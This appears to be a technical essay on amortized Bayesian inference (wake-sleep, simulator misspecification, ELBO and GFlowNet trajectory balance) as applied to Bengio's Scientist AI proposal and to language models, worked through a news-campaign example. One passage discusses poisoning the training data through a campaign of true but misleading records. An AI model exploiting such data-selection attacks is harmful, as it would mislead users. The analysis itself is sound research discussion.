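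Wiblin also asked how the model could learn about politics or psychology, where almost all the data are things people said. Bengio replied that proofs, program outputs and scientific measurements would teach the model what a factual statement is, and that the model would use this form of statement for other subjects too. He said that training requires some verified facts, but mainly to teach the form, so it hardly matters that they concern other subjects. The model would also favor hypotheses that cohere with its other inferences. Wiblin could imagine this transfer going well or failing completely. Bengio expected a failure to show up as low confidence, with probabilities far from 0 and 1.

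A model that contains the rival explanations but lacks the data to choose among them will probably produce low confidence. Omitting the campaign from the model has the opposite effect, raising the probability from 0.607 to 0.947. Verified outcomes of past news stories would correct this, but verified theorems would not, because they carry no information about how often news sources coordinate.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a blog post, objects that no amount of passive observation can identify the correct causal model. Two things may be correlated because one causes the other, because they share a cause, or because of how the data was selected. The post argues that telling these apart requires either causal assumptions or actions in the world, and LawZero's predictor does not act during training. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find: causes generally come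 before effects, and people are usually right when they describe causes. The blogger answered that a system relying on the second assumption would only index human knowledge.

The objection is correct as a general point about inference, but it matters more in some cases than in others. The training data can include other people's experiments, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system could learn from the recorded actions of any agent. Where no such records exist, a Bayesian model should spread its probability over the causal models that fit the data. When three sources agree, the competing models are the two in the example, a common cause and independent reporting of a true claim. The result then depends heavily on the choice of prior, and relying on people's own causal descriptions would again treat assertions as evidence of truth.

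At the same talk, another audience member suggested that someone who knew about the labeling step could poison the data. Bengio replied that developers must secure the collection process and reserve the factual label for statements they know to be true. Those precautions would stop a forged web page or a false entry among the facts. They would not stop a campaign to spread a false claim, because every record it creates, such as "this outlet asserted the claim on this date", is true. Bengio and colleagues' analysis requires that nobody has chosen the data adversarially, so it does not cover attacks through data selection.

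### Using a language model as the generative model

Writing a recipe for the whole world is hard, and language models already contain a great deal of knowledge about it. An engineer might therefore use a language model as the generative model. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) does this for chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes between a question and its answer. Given a question X and an answer Y, the latent variable Z is the text of the reasoning that connects them:

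p(Z | X, Y) = p(X, Z, Y) / Σ p(X, Z′, Y)

Summing over every possible text Z′ is infeasible, but the joint weight in the numerator is just the product of the language model's probabilities for each token of the combined text. The method fine-tunes a language model with a GFlowNet objective to sample each chain of thought with probability proportional to this weight. The samples are varied, which helps when a program combines the answers from several chains.

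This is posterior inference, with a prior, a likelihood and an amortized sampler, but the posterior is over texts. The prior for a thought is the probability that the language model would write it after X, and the likelihood is the probability that the model would then continue with Y. If the language model has learned its training text perfectly, both probabilities are facts about what people write.

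In the running example, X is the three articles, and we again assume that one commentator in twenty suspects a campaign. If what people write next, Y, is equally likely whatever the comment, a perfect sampler for this posterior proposes a campaign 5% of the time, as does a direct imitator, whereas the full recipe gives 0.395. If Y were a headline about the outlets retracting their stories, the campaign comment would gain weight, but only to the extent that people who write such comments are more likely to write such headlines later. Z can include the sentence "the claim is true", but its probability is the probability that someone wrote that sentence, not that the claim is true.

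The difference is smaller for arithmetic, where Y can be an answer that someone has checked. That check is outside evidence, which we don't have for a new claim that appears in three articles.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a good model of contextualized statements could, in principle, recover ordinary next-token predictions. For any beginning of a text, one can define a statement that is true if the text continues with a given token, whatever follows, and ask the model how probable that statement is. In general, one cannot recover a model of contextualized statements from next-token predictions, because two such models can assign the same probability to every text but different probabilities to the claim being true, as the running example and its swapped version do.

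LawZero's theoretical design therefore trains its predictor from scratch. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the organization also plans to fine-tune existing language models on contextualized data, which costs much less but gives up the mathematical guarantees. An existing model initially treats a factual query as more text to continue, so fine-tuning has to teach it to interpret the query differently.

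## Training the sampler on data the model generates

A finished generative model can generate training data for the sampler, and the sleep phase trains the sampler only on this data. Scientists who use simulators routinely use this method. Its weakness is that the network is trained on observations generated by the model but has to be used on real ones.

### Learning the posterior by counting

In the running example, suppose a computer draws t, b and the three assertions 1,000 times. On average, the results look like this:

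| Sources asserting the claim | Cases | Cases in which the claim is true | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 486 | 295 | 0.607 |
| 2 | 174 | 94 | 0.543 |
| 1 | 196 | 10 | 0.054 |
| 0 | 144 | 0.4 | 0.003 |

The share in the top row, 295/486, matches the posterior probability from Bayes' rule, although the computer only drew hidden facts and kept count.

An estimate from a single run of 1,000 cases would typically differ from 0.607 by about two percentage points. With a million cases, the typical error falls below 0.1 percentage points.

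When there are too many possible observations to tabulate, a network replaces counting. It takes the assertions as input and assigns each explanation a probability. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the hidden facts the computer had drawn. For t alone, a probability of 0.607 after three assertions gives an average loss of 0.67 (in natural logarithms). A probability of 0.947, the posterior under the recipe without campaigns, gives 1.19, so training pushes the network away from that answer.

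### Why generated pairs lead to the posterior

Over all generated pairs of explanation z and observation x, the average loss of a sampler q is

−E over p(z, x) of log q(z | x) = E over p(x) of [ H(p(z | x)) + KL(p(z | x) ‖ q(z | x)) ]

Because p(z) × p(x | z) = p(x) × p(z | x), drawing z first and then x, as the recipe does, gives pairs with the same distribution as drawing x first and then z from the posterior. For a given x, the average of −log q is therefore the entropy H of the posterior plus the forward KL, the same split as in text prediction. Only the KL term depends on the sampler, so training minimizes the forward KL averaged over generated observations.

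Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, derive the same loss from the opposite direction. They start with the user's goal of a small forward KL averaged over real observations. Because that would require draws from the true posterior, they replace the real observations with generated ones. This achieves the user's goal only if the generated observations have the same distribution as real ones.

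The result also depends on which part of each generated case the network is trained to predict. *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (2026) discusses networks that train on datasets drawn from a prior and predict a held-out observation. The best such network matches the model's forecast of the next observation. In the example, it would output 0.926, the probability that a fourth source asserts the claim. To get 0.607, the engineer has to train the network to predict t instead.

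### The wake-sleep algorithm

The sleep phase was originally one of two alternating phases in an algorithm that learns the generative model and the sampler together. The 1995 version uses layers of units that are either on or off. One set of connections runs down from hidden causes to data and forms the generative model. Another set runs up from data to causes and forms the recognition network, an early amortized sampler.

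1. In the wake phase, the recognition network receives a real observation and draws values for the hidden units, layer by layer.
2. The algorithm treats those values as correct and adjusts the generative connections to make them, and the observation, more probable.
3. In the sleep phase, the generative model draws values for the hidden units from the top layer down, and then an observation. The inventors called the result a fantasy.
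4. The algorithm adjusts the recognition connections to make the hidden values behind the fantasy more probable.

Each adjustment to a connection uses only local information. The change is proportional to the sending unit's activity times the difference between the receiving unit's actual state and its predicted probability.

The wake and sleep phases have different objectives. Bornschein and Bengio (2014) explain in *Reweighted Wake-Sleep* that the wake phase raises a lower bound on log p(x) for real observations, and that the gap between the bound and log p(x) is the reverse KL. Tightening the bound would require the sampler to reduce reverse KL on real observations. The sleep phase instead reduces forward KL on generated ones, and a step that reduces one divergence can increase the other. Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022) note in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* that the algorithm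 is therefore not guaranteed to converge. It can still work well. When its inventors trained it on small images of bars, they measured a final divergence of only 0.08 bits between the sampler and the posterior.

The missing guarantee matters less if the generative model stays fixed, because the sleep phase is then ordinary supervised learning with a constant target. Fixing the model also protects its assumptions about truth, such as what share of the claims backed by campaigns are true. The wake phase fits the model to observed assertions, which cannot reveal that share, so it cannot correct the model if this assumption drifts during training.

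The original recognition network was also limited because it drew the units within a layer independently, while variables are often dependent in the posterior. After three assertions in the example, the claim is usually either true without a campaign or false with one. A sampler that draws t and b independently and is trained with forward KL matches the marginal probability of each, 0.607 for a true claim and 0.395 for a campaign. It therefore proposes "true, with a campaign" 24% of the time, when the posterior probability is 2.5%, and "false, with a campaign" 16% of the time, when the posterior probability is 37%. Networks that draw one variable at a time, each conditioned on those already drawn, avoid this problem.

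### What generated data provide and what they miss

The main benefit is an unlimited supply of examples whose labels are always correct for the generated case, because each label is the value of t that the computer drew. The network therefore has no human verdicts to imitate. Human labelers who were fooled by every campaign would teach it to answer three assertions with 0.977.

The sleep phase also easily handles latent variables that can only be 0 or 1. Variational autoencoders, a popular kind of generative model with an amortized sampler, usually train the sampler by tracking how small changes in a latent value change the loss, which doesn't work for binary variables. The sleep phase doesn't need these small changes because it only adjusts the probability that the network gives to a value already drawn. It also works when p(x | z) can't be calculated, as long as a computer can sample from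 the model, as is the case for many scientific simulators.

This drawback follows from the loss, which weights each observation by how often the model generates it. If the recipe has thirty sources instead of three, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.352 that the claim is true when nineteen of them assert it, and 0.919 when twenty do. But nineteen assertions occur only once in about 12,300 generated cases, and twenty once in about 6,500. A thousand cases will usually contain neither, so the network has to extrapolate where the right answer changes fastest.

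This matters because such observations can be more common in reality than in the data the model generates. Suppose that in a real campaign each source asserts the claim with probability 2/3 instead of with certainty. Twenty of the thirty sources then assert the claim in about one case in 34, and the claim is true in only 6.7% of those cases.

The sampler can now be wrong for two reasons. Its answer may be far from 0.919 because it was trained on almost no cases like this observation, which generating more cases would fix. But 0.919 is also far from 0.067 because the recipe leaves out leaky campaigns, and more training on the recipe's output would not correct that. Most experiments on mismatch measure the first kind of error, the network's failure to match its own model's posterior, even when that model is wrong.

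### Returning to real observations with importance weights

The inventors of wake-sleep had already pointed out that the sleep phase trains the recognition network on fantasies, which look quite unlike real data early in training. Bornschein and Bengio's reweighted wake-sleep adds updates on real observations. Suppose that a badly trained sampler gives these probabilities after three assertions:

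| Explanation | Joint weight | Sampler's probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, no campaign | 0.2829 | 0.900 | 0.31 |
| True, with a campaign | 0.0120 | 0.025 | 0.48 |
| False, with a campaign | 0.1800 | 0.050 | 3.60 |
| False, no campaign | 0.0113 | 0.025 | 0.45 |

The method then works as follows.

1. The sampler draws K explanations for a real observation.
2. A program divides the joint weight of each by the sampler's probability for it. The result is the ratio in the last column, which statisticians call an importance weight.
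3. The program divides each ratio by the sum of the K ratios, so that they add up to one.
4. Training raises the sampler's probability for each drawn explanation in proportion to its normalized weight. The same weights can also guide updates to the generative model.

If K is 2 and the sampler draws "true, no campaign" and "false, with a campaign", the normalized weights are 0.08 and 0.92. Training therefore favors the second explanation, to which the sampler had given too little probability. On average, this approximates an update that reduces forward KL on real observations, and it doesn't require samples from the posterior.

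The approximation is biased when K is small, because each explanation is weighted only against the others that the sampler drew. With K = 1, the single weight is always one, so the sampler trains on its own output, which on average does not change it. With K = 5, "false, with a campaign" is missing from 77% of batches. Averaged over all batches, it receives only about 17% of the weight, although its posterior probability is 37%. With K = 100, it receives about 35%. Training with K = 5 still moves the sampler in the right direction, since 17% is more than the sampler's current 5%, and the bias shrinks as the sampler improves.

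In Bornschein and Bengio's experiments, five or ten draws were enough for good results. They measured performance by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when new data are more probable under the generative model. For a model with one layer of 200 hidden units, ordinary wake-sleep scored 116.3 and the reweighted version 103.1. Using a recognition network that could represent dependencies among hidden units lowered the reweighted version's score to 95.0. The best results came from updating the sampler on both real and generated observations.

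Unlike the sleep phase, reweighting requires a program that can calculate the joint weight of every proposed explanation, so it can't be used directly with a simulator that only produces outputs.

### Mixing real and generated images

Zhang and colleagues tested how the choice of observations affects the sampler in variational autoencoders for images. In their first experiment, they trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits and treated images it generated as the real data, so the generative model was correct by construction. They used 10,000 of these images for training and 1,000 for testing. A new sampler trained on fresh images from the generative model did better on the test images than one trained only on the 10,000 training images, because the second sampler overfitted.

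The advantage was less clear with real photographs and digits. Zhang and colleagues found that even a well-trained generative model did not always produce images similar enough to real ones, and that training only on generated images could make the sampler worse. An equal mixture of real and generated images worked best, as measured by bits per dimension (roughly the storage needed for each pixel value, so lower is better).

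| Dataset | Standard training on real images | Half real, half generated |
|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white digits | 0.200 | 0.187 |
| Grayscale digits | 1.543 | 1.513 |
| CIFAR10 photographs | 4.592 | 4.572 |

The gains are small but useful for compression. On the black-and-white digits, refining the standard sampler separately for each image took more than twice as long to reach the same compression. For the generated half of the photograph training data, Zhang and colleagues drew latent values by running the sampler on real photographs, because values drawn from the prior can produce blurry or invalid images.

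Their mixture used reverse KL on both kinds of image, so its results are evidence about where observations should come from rather than about forward KL. The ordinary sleep phase scored worse than the mixture, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to the sleep phase because lowering reverse KL directly improves bits per dimension.

### When simulators differ from reality

The closest evidence on samplers trained only on generated data comes from neural posterior estimation, a method used in the sciences. Researchers run a simulator with many different settings and train a network to infer the settings from the output. The simulator is the generative model, and the settings are the latent variables.

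A review, *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025), says that realistic applications frequently violate the assumption that the simulator matches the process behind the data. The test cases in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) include an epidemic model that omits weekend reporting delays and a tumor model that omits dead cells in the core. Another case uses a correct simulator with the wrong prior, because the observed stars are poorer in metals than the galaxy's stars in general.

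Cannon, Ward and Schmon (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference*, give an example simple enough to solve exactly. A simulator draws 100 numbers from a bell curve with an unknown center and a standard deviation of 1, then outputs the sample mean and sample standard deviation. The network has to infer the center from these two values. The exact posterior depends only on the sample mean, because the sample standard deviation carries no information about the center.

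Cannon and colleagues then added noise to the numbers, raising their standard deviation to about 2.2, while the simulator almost never produces one above 1.3. The network had learned to infer the center when the standard deviation was near 1, but it had not learned to ignore an unusual standard deviation. Its posterior was badly wrong, and another neural method, which learns the likelihood instead of the posterior, put the center in an entirely different range.

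A sampler for news could fail in the same way. The exact posterior in the example doesn't depend on an article's length, since the recipe doesn't connect length with truth. A network trained only on short articles may still change its answer when given a long one.

The main benchmark used three simulators, with 50 observations for each and five levels of mismatch, starting from none. One mismatch was just a burst of volatility in a simulated financial market. Cannon and colleagues could always sample the model's exact posterior for comparison. As the mismatch grew, the neural methods became less predictable and usually more overconfident, so the ranges they produced left out too much of the exact posterior.

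Cannon and colleagues also tried averaging several independently trained networks and using a training method meant to improve generalization as possible remedies. Both helped in some cases, but neither always prevented failure. An older method without neural networks, which keeps the simulations that most resemble the observation, performed well on two of the three simulators.

Schmitt and colleagues found that fairly mild contamination caused large errors. They used a standard model of how people make quick choices to infer features such as caution from reaction times. They replaced 10% of the simulated reaction times with very fast guesses, very slow responses or both, then compared the network's posterior with one from MCMC on the same model. Both methods used the same incorrect assumptions, so any difference came from the network.

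| Reaction times | Median distance from the MCMC posterior |
|---|---|
| No contamination | 0.25 |
| 10% slow responses | 0.55 |
| 10% fast and slow responses | 1.90 |
| 10% fast guesses | 2.66 |

In another experiment, they trained a network to infer handwriting style from images of the digits 0 to 4. Its typical error was 0.109 on new images of those digits, but between 0.745 and 0.993 on the digits 5 to 9. The distorted posteriors in these studies can still look normal, so a user may not notice the distortion from the output alone.

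Some simulators avoid this problem. Schmitt and colleagues found that Germany's reported COVID-19 cases from March and April 2020 fell well within the range that an epidemic model generated, so a network trained on that model's simulations was at least applied to data similar to its training data.

When the model is wrong, MCMC is wrong too, but its error is easier to interpret. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) points out that, with enough data, MCMC converges to the parameter values that bring the incorrect model closest to the real process in KL divergence. A network working outside its training range has no such guarantee. Ward, Cannon and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism*, describe the results as "misleading and erratic posteriors". Their own method explicitly models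 the difference between simulated and real data, but it must run MCMC for each new observation, so it loses much of the speed of amortization.

### Training on real data without labels

A newer approach uses real observations during training, even though nobody knows the hidden facts behind them. It starts from a rearrangement of Bayes' rule:

p(x) = p(x | z) × p(z) / p(z | x)

The left side doesn't depend on z, so the right side must be the same for every explanation. In the example, 0.2829/0.582 and 0.1800/0.370 both equal 0.486, the total weight of three assertions. The badly trained sampler above gave ratios from 0.31 to 3.60, and we can detect the error from their spread without knowing whether the claim is true. Trajectory balance uses the same ratio.

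Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, turn this into a loss. For each real observation, they draw explanations from the current sampler and calculate the variance of

log p(x | z) + log p(z) − log q(z | x)

They add this variance to the usual loss on generated pairs. The variance would be about 0.29 for the badly trained sampler and is zero for a perfect one.

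In the simplest test, the sampler had to infer ten unknown means. When trained on only 1,024 simulated pairs, it failed completely once the observations were far enough from the simulated ones, and its posterior collapsed almost to a single point. Adding 32 unlabeled observations to the training data made the posterior nearly exact, even for observations far from anything in either training set. As few as four gave a clear improvement. With 100 unknown means, adding unlabeled observations still helped, but the posterior was no longer nearly exact.

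Mishra and colleagues also modeled yearly air passenger traffic from 15 European countries to the United States between 2004 and 2019. A network trained on 1,024 simulations was highly inaccurate for many countries. After they added real data from eight countries to the training set, it agreed closely with MCMC for all but one of the 15. This result is stronger evidence than their test on a model of nerve cells, in which the unlabeled observations came from the same simulator with a wider range of settings.

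The method works best when a program can calculate the likelihood exactly. If a second network has to learn the likelihood, the two networks can satisfy the equation together while both are wrong. For example, a sampler that always returns the prior is consistent with a likelihood that gives each observation the same probability under every explanation. The loss on simulated pairs discourages this. With a learned likelihood, the combined method still beat ordinary training, but it was less accurate than with a known likelihood.

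Real data can also keep changing after the first round of training. *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) trains on simulations first, then applies the self-consistency loss to each new set of real data. It also stores a small number of earlier observations and trains on them again, so that the network doesn't become less accurate on earlier data.

Mishra and colleagues prove that, when the likelihood is known, their self-consistency loss is lowest only at the model's own posterior, wherever the real observations come from. With the recipe that leaves out campaigns, training on real articles with this loss would therefore still lead the sampler to output 0.947 for three assertions.

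*Addressing Misspecification in Simulation-based Inference through Data-driven Calibration* (Wehenkel, Gamella and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of real observations whose hidden quantities have also been measured. For news, the equivalent would be past stories with verified outcomes. These are harder to obtain than unlabeled articles, but they can show where the generative model itself is wrong.

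## Training the sampler on the model's probabilities

The sleep phase needs only draws from the generative model. Reverse KL and trajectory balance instead use the joint weight of each explanation z, R(z) = p(z) × p(x | z), so they can train directly on real observations x. These methods either do not need the total weight, which is 0.4862 in the running example, or estimate it during training.

### The evidence lower bound

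By Bayes' rule, p(x) = R(z) / p(z | x) for every explanation z. Taking logarithms, then adding and subtracting log q(z | x), gives

log p(x) = [log R(z) − log q(z | x)] + [log q(z | x) − log p(z | x)]

This holds for each explanation, so it also holds on average over explanations drawn from the sampler q:

log p(x) = E over q of [log R(z) − log q(z | x)] + KL(q‖p)

The last term is the reverse KL, which is never negative, so the average before it can't exceed log p(x). Statisticians call p(x) the evidence and this average the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. A program can estimate the ELBO from the sampler's proposals, using only each proposal's joint weight and its probability under the sampler.

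The left side depends on the generative model but not on the sampler, so if the model stays fixed, any change to the sampler that raises the ELBO lowers the reverse KL by the same amount. This holds for real articles as well as generated ones.

For three assertions, log p(x) is log 0.4862 = −0.721. The table compares three samplers and lists their probabilities for (t, b) in the order (1,0), (1,1), (0,1), (0,0).

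| Sampler | Probabilities | ELBO | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.250, 0.250, 0.250, 0.250 | −1.584 | 0.863 |
| The badly trained sampler from the reweighting example | 0.900, 0.025, 0.050, 0.025 | −1.016 | 0.295 |
| Exact posterior | 0.582, 0.025, 0.370, 0.023 | −0.721 | 0 |

The badly trained sampler does much better than the uniform one, although it proposes "false, with a campaign" only 5% of the time.

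When the latent variables are discrete, engineers usually raise the ELBO with the REINFORCE estimator. The sampler draws an explanation z, and the program computes log q(z | x) − log R(z). The larger this number, the more strongly the update lowers the explanation's probability. Single updates are very noisy, so engineers subtract a baseline from the number, typically its recent average. Because the baseline is the same for every explanation and the probabilities sum to one, its effects cancel out and the average update doesn't change.

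### The trajectory balance loss

A GFlowNet builds an explanation in steps, such as choosing t and then b. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, proposed a loss for a complete sequence of steps τ that ends in explanation z:

L(τ) = ( log [ Z × P_F(τ) / ( R(z) × P_B(τ | z) ) ] )²

- Z is an estimate of the total weight. Training adjusts it along with the network, and its correct value in the example is 0.4862.
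- P_F(τ) is the forward probability, the product of the probabilities that the sampler gave to the steps it took.
- R(z) is the joint weight of the finished explanation.
- P_B(τ | z) is the backward probability. When several sequences lead to the same explanation, it divides the explanation's weight among them, in shares that add up to one.

If the sampler always chooses t before b, only one sequence leads to each explanation, so P_B is 1 and P_F is q(z | x). The same is true of text written from left to right. If the sampler could choose t and b in either order, two sequences would lead to each explanation, and P_B could be one half for each. Causal diagrams have many more sequences, because a sampler can add the same arrows in many orders.

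If the loss is zero for every sequence, the sampler draws exactly from the posterior. Zero loss means that

Z × P_F(τ) = R(z) × P_B(τ | z)

Summing both sides over all sequences that end in the same z gives Z × q(z | x) = R(z), because the forward probabilities sum to q(z | x), the sampler's total probability of producing that explanation, and the backward shares sum to one. Summing this over all explanations gives Z = p(x), since the sampler's probabilities also sum to one. So q(z | x) = R(z) / p(x), which is the posterior.

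In the example, a perfect sampler draws t = 0 with probability 0.3935 and then b = 1 with probability 0.941, so the probability of "false, with a campaign" is 0.370. Multiplying that probability by 0.4862 recovers the joint weight of 0.180.

The proof requires zero loss on every sequence, including those rarely sampled during training. It also takes the weights as given, so under the recipe without campaigns, a sampler with zero loss still answers "true" 94.7% of the time.

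Earlier GFlowNet losses compared neighboring steps, so an unexpected weight at the end of a sequence could take many updates to affect the first steps. Trajectory balance adjusts every step at once. Whitammer and colleagues tested it on short proteins that might kill microbes, using a classifier's score as the weight. The 100 best proteins from trajectory balance scored 0.85 and differed from one another by 18.4 edits on average, compared with 0.78 and 12.6 for an earlier loss. However, trajectory balance updates can be noisier, because each depends on a whole sequence.

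### One step on the running example

Suppose training begins with Z = 1 and a sampler that gives each of the four explanations a probability of 0.25. The loss is the square of the error, log(Z × q / R).

| Explanation | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| True, no campaign (1,0) | −0.12 | 0.02 |
| True, with a campaign (1,1) | 3.04 | 9.2 |
| False, with a campaign (0,1) | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| False, no campaign (0,0) | 3.09 | 9.6 |

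A positive error means the sampler's probability is too high for the current Z. Almost all of the loss comes from the two improbable explanations, so training first lowers the probability the sampler gives them.

The error for "false, with a campaign" is also positive, although 0.25 is below its posterior probability of 0.370, because Z = 1 is about twice the correct total. If the sampler drew only this explanation, the update would lower its probability when it should rise. Averaged over all four explanations, the update raises it, because an explanation gains probability if its error is below the average of 1.58. For a sampler with one adjustable score per explanation, one step of this averaged update at a learning rate of 1 changes the four probabilities from 0.25 each to 0.454, 0.093, 0.362 and 0.091.

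Z changes too, rising toward 0.4862 as the sampler improves, because the value of log Z that best fits a sampler's own draws is that sampler's ELBO. For the uniform sampler, the Z that minimizes the average loss is 0.205. The logarithm of 0.205 is −1.584, which is that sampler's ELBO.

### Proposition 1

Proposition 1 of *GFlowNets and variational inference*, by Whitammer and colleagues, makes the relation to reverse KL exact. Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to the sampler's parameters. Then

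∇ KL(q‖p) = ½ × E over the sampler's own draws of ∇ L(τ)

The KL term is the ordinary reverse KL when each explanation has one sequence, but it compares the probabilities of whole sequences when an explanation has several.

1. The gradient of a squared error is twice the error times the gradient of the error. Here the gradient of the error is the gradient of log P_F(τ).
2. The error is log Z plus log [P_F(τ) / (R(z) × P_B(τ | z))].
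3. The part with log Z averages to zero over the sampler's own draws, for the same reason that a REINFORCE baseline does.
4. What remains is twice the REINFORCE gradient of the reverse KL.

When training is on-policy, Z therefore has no effect on the average update to the sampler. It acts as a baseline that reduces noise, and training log Z by gradient descent is equivalent to keeping a running average. Like reverse KL, on-policy trajectory balance tends to drop explanations that the sampler rarely proposes. Later variants such as f-Trajectory Balance are meant to counter this.

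The two methods differ when the draws come from a source other than the sampler. Reverse KL is an average over the sampler's proposals, so a program that uses other draws must correct each update with an importance weight. This weight is the sampler's probability for the explanation divided by the source's probability for it.

If the badly trained sampler proposes "false, with a campaign" 5% of the time and the source draws all four explanations equally often, the neglected explanation appears in 25% of draws, but its importance weight is 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. The weighted update is therefore the same on average as before, so the extra draws don't give the explanation more influence. The weights also add noise, especially for long sequences, where they are products of many ratios. If the sampler is half as likely as the source to take each of twenty steps, the weight is about one in a million.

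Trajectory balance doesn't need these weights. Its loss is zero on every sequence when the sampler is exact, so the same sampler minimizes it for any source that can produce every sequence. With Z correct, "false, with a campaign" has a loss of about 4.0, and it now appears in a quarter of draws instead of a twentieth. The source still matters if the network is too inflexible to match the posterior, because it determines which errors contribute most to the loss.

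### Experiments from 2022

Whitammer and colleagues compared these methods on three problems. In the first, a sampler moved one cell at a time across a 128 × 128 grid and chose where to stop. The weight was high in four regions near the corners and very low between them. Methods that used forward KL found all four regions sooner but didn't reproduce their shapes accurately. Trajectory balance also found all four and matched their shapes more closely. It learned much faster when it was trained on draws from a version of the sampler that was less likely to stop early.

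In the second problem, the sampler assembled molecules from chemical building blocks. Each molecule's weight depended on how strongly a neural network predicted it would bind to a certain enzyme. There were too many molecules to compute the target distribution, so the researchers checked whether the sampler gave higher probability to held-out molecules with higher weights. They ran trajectory balance and reverse KL, each on-policy and off-policy, with four learning rates and four settings for how sharply the target favored the best molecules, for 64 combinations in all.

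Trajectory balance and reverse KL performed similarly on-policy, as Proposition 1 predicts, although reverse KL was more sensitive to the learning rate. With off-policy samples, trajectory balance performed best of the four, but reverse KL did worse than it had on-policy. Off-policy forward KL did even worse, and its average correlation was at most 0.1 in every setting.

The third problem gives the clearest results because the exact posterior was available. The sampler had to infer which of five variables cause which others from 100 observations. Five variables allow about 29,000 possible causal diagrams, few enough to enumerate. Deleu recommends a posterior over diagrams instead of a single answer because several diagrams can fit the data equally well yet have very different consequences, so choosing one arbitrarily could lead to unsafe decisions. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence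 between the sampler and the posterior, which treats the two distributions symmetrically and is zero when they match perfectly.

| Training method | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy trajectory balance | 0.0000004 | 0.000009 | 0.0005 |
| On-policy trajectory balance | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.277 |
| On-policy reverse KL | 0.022 | 0.125 | 0.306 |
| Off-policy reverse KL | 0.014 | 0.605 | 0.656 |

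Here too, the two on-policy methods had similar accuracy, and both became much less accurate as the number of diagrams grew. Off-policy trajectory balance remained nearly exact. An older GFlowNet loss, also trained off-policy, did about as well, so the advantage comes from combining exploratory draws with a loss that can use them unweighted, rather than from trajectory balance specifically. The problems were small, and each sampler learned the posterior for a single dataset, so the experiment didn't test whether one network could learn the posteriors for many different observations.

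### Sampling from a language model's posterior

*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* then applied these losses to text. Its sampler of hidden text starts as a copy of the language model whose posterior it has to learn. The sampler trains on a mixture of its own draws, draws from a version of itself with altered randomness, and stored earlier draws. The loss is related to trajectory balance but also compares parts of a sequence.

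In a simple demonstration, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was prompted for a random whole number between 0 and 100. The original model strongly favored some numbers, with a KL divergence of 3.37 from the uniform distribution. GFlowNet training reduced this to about 0.0001. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that maximizes average reward, trained the model to give valid numbers but left their frequencies highly uneven. Every valid number earned the same reward, so evening out the frequencies would not have raised the average.

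In a harder test, the model added and subtracted several numbers using a calculator that could handle only two at a time. The latent text was the sequence of calculations. Training used problems with three or four numbers, including 50 worked solutions.

| Numbers in the problem | Supervised training | PPO | GFlowNet training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72.1% | 30.6% | 95.2% |
| 4 | 19.6% | 13.7% | 75.4% |
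| 5 (longer than in training) | 12.8% | 5.6% | 40.7% |

PPO found sequences that had high probability under the language model but weren't valid uses of the calculator. The paper attributes the GFlowNet's better results to matching the whole distribution instead of seeking its highest point, which makes the sampler less vulnerable to flaws in the weights.

GFlowNet training also did better at filling in the missing fourth sentence of five-sentence stories. It scored 0.184 on a measure of similarity to the original sentence, compared with 0.094 for supervised training and 0.081 for prompting. In classifying movie reviews as factual or opinionated, its advantage depended on having little labeled data. With ten labeled reviews, it was right 71.4% of the time, compared with 64.3% for supervised training. With fifty, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 89.7% for supervised training.

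The paper notes that the method improves inference but not the knowledge in the language model, so it doesn't address problems such as hallucination.

### Larger models and rewards

Later work mostly replaces the probability of a known ending with a reward for the whole answer. Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, train a model to produce answer y to question x with probability proportional to

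π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π_ref is the original language model, r is the reward, and β controls how much the reward matters. This has the form of a posterior, with the original model as the prior and the reward factor as the likelihood, but its meaning depends on the reward. In the running example, suppose 5% of the original model's answers express suspicion of a campaign. Raising this to the posterior probability of 39.5% would require those answers to have a reward about 2.5β higher than the others. If the reward reflects only what readers find convincing, there is no reason to expect that difference.

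Because trajectory balance can learn from old draws, the system has several processors continually generate and store answers while another trains the model on them, so neither process has to wait for the other. The system estimates log Z, instead of learning it, by averaging log R − log q over 20 answers to the same question. The average loss for that question is then the variance of log R − log q, the same quantity that Mishra and colleagues add to the sleep phase for unlabeled observations.

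Bartoldson and colleagues tested the system on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using a model with about 1 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 40.3% to an average of 54.6% over three runs, each taking 82 minutes on four processors. VinePPO, a variant of PPO and the only baseline with comparable accuracy, took nearly 50 times as long by their estimate.

They also trained a small model to summarize Reddit posts and had a larger model judge the summaries. The small model's summaries won 86% of the time. PPO also won 86%, and online DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, won 85%. Training was about five times as fast as with a version of online DPO that also generates answers and trains in parallel.

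Old draws were less useful in practice than the theory might suggest. The ideal solution is the same for any source of draws that can produce every answer, but some of those sources may still work poorly when training lasts only a few hundred updates. On summarization, the trained model won 82% of the time when 50% of the draws had to be recent, 80% when 60% did, and 67% when only 40% did. On the math problems, the best settings used recent draws 95% of the time.

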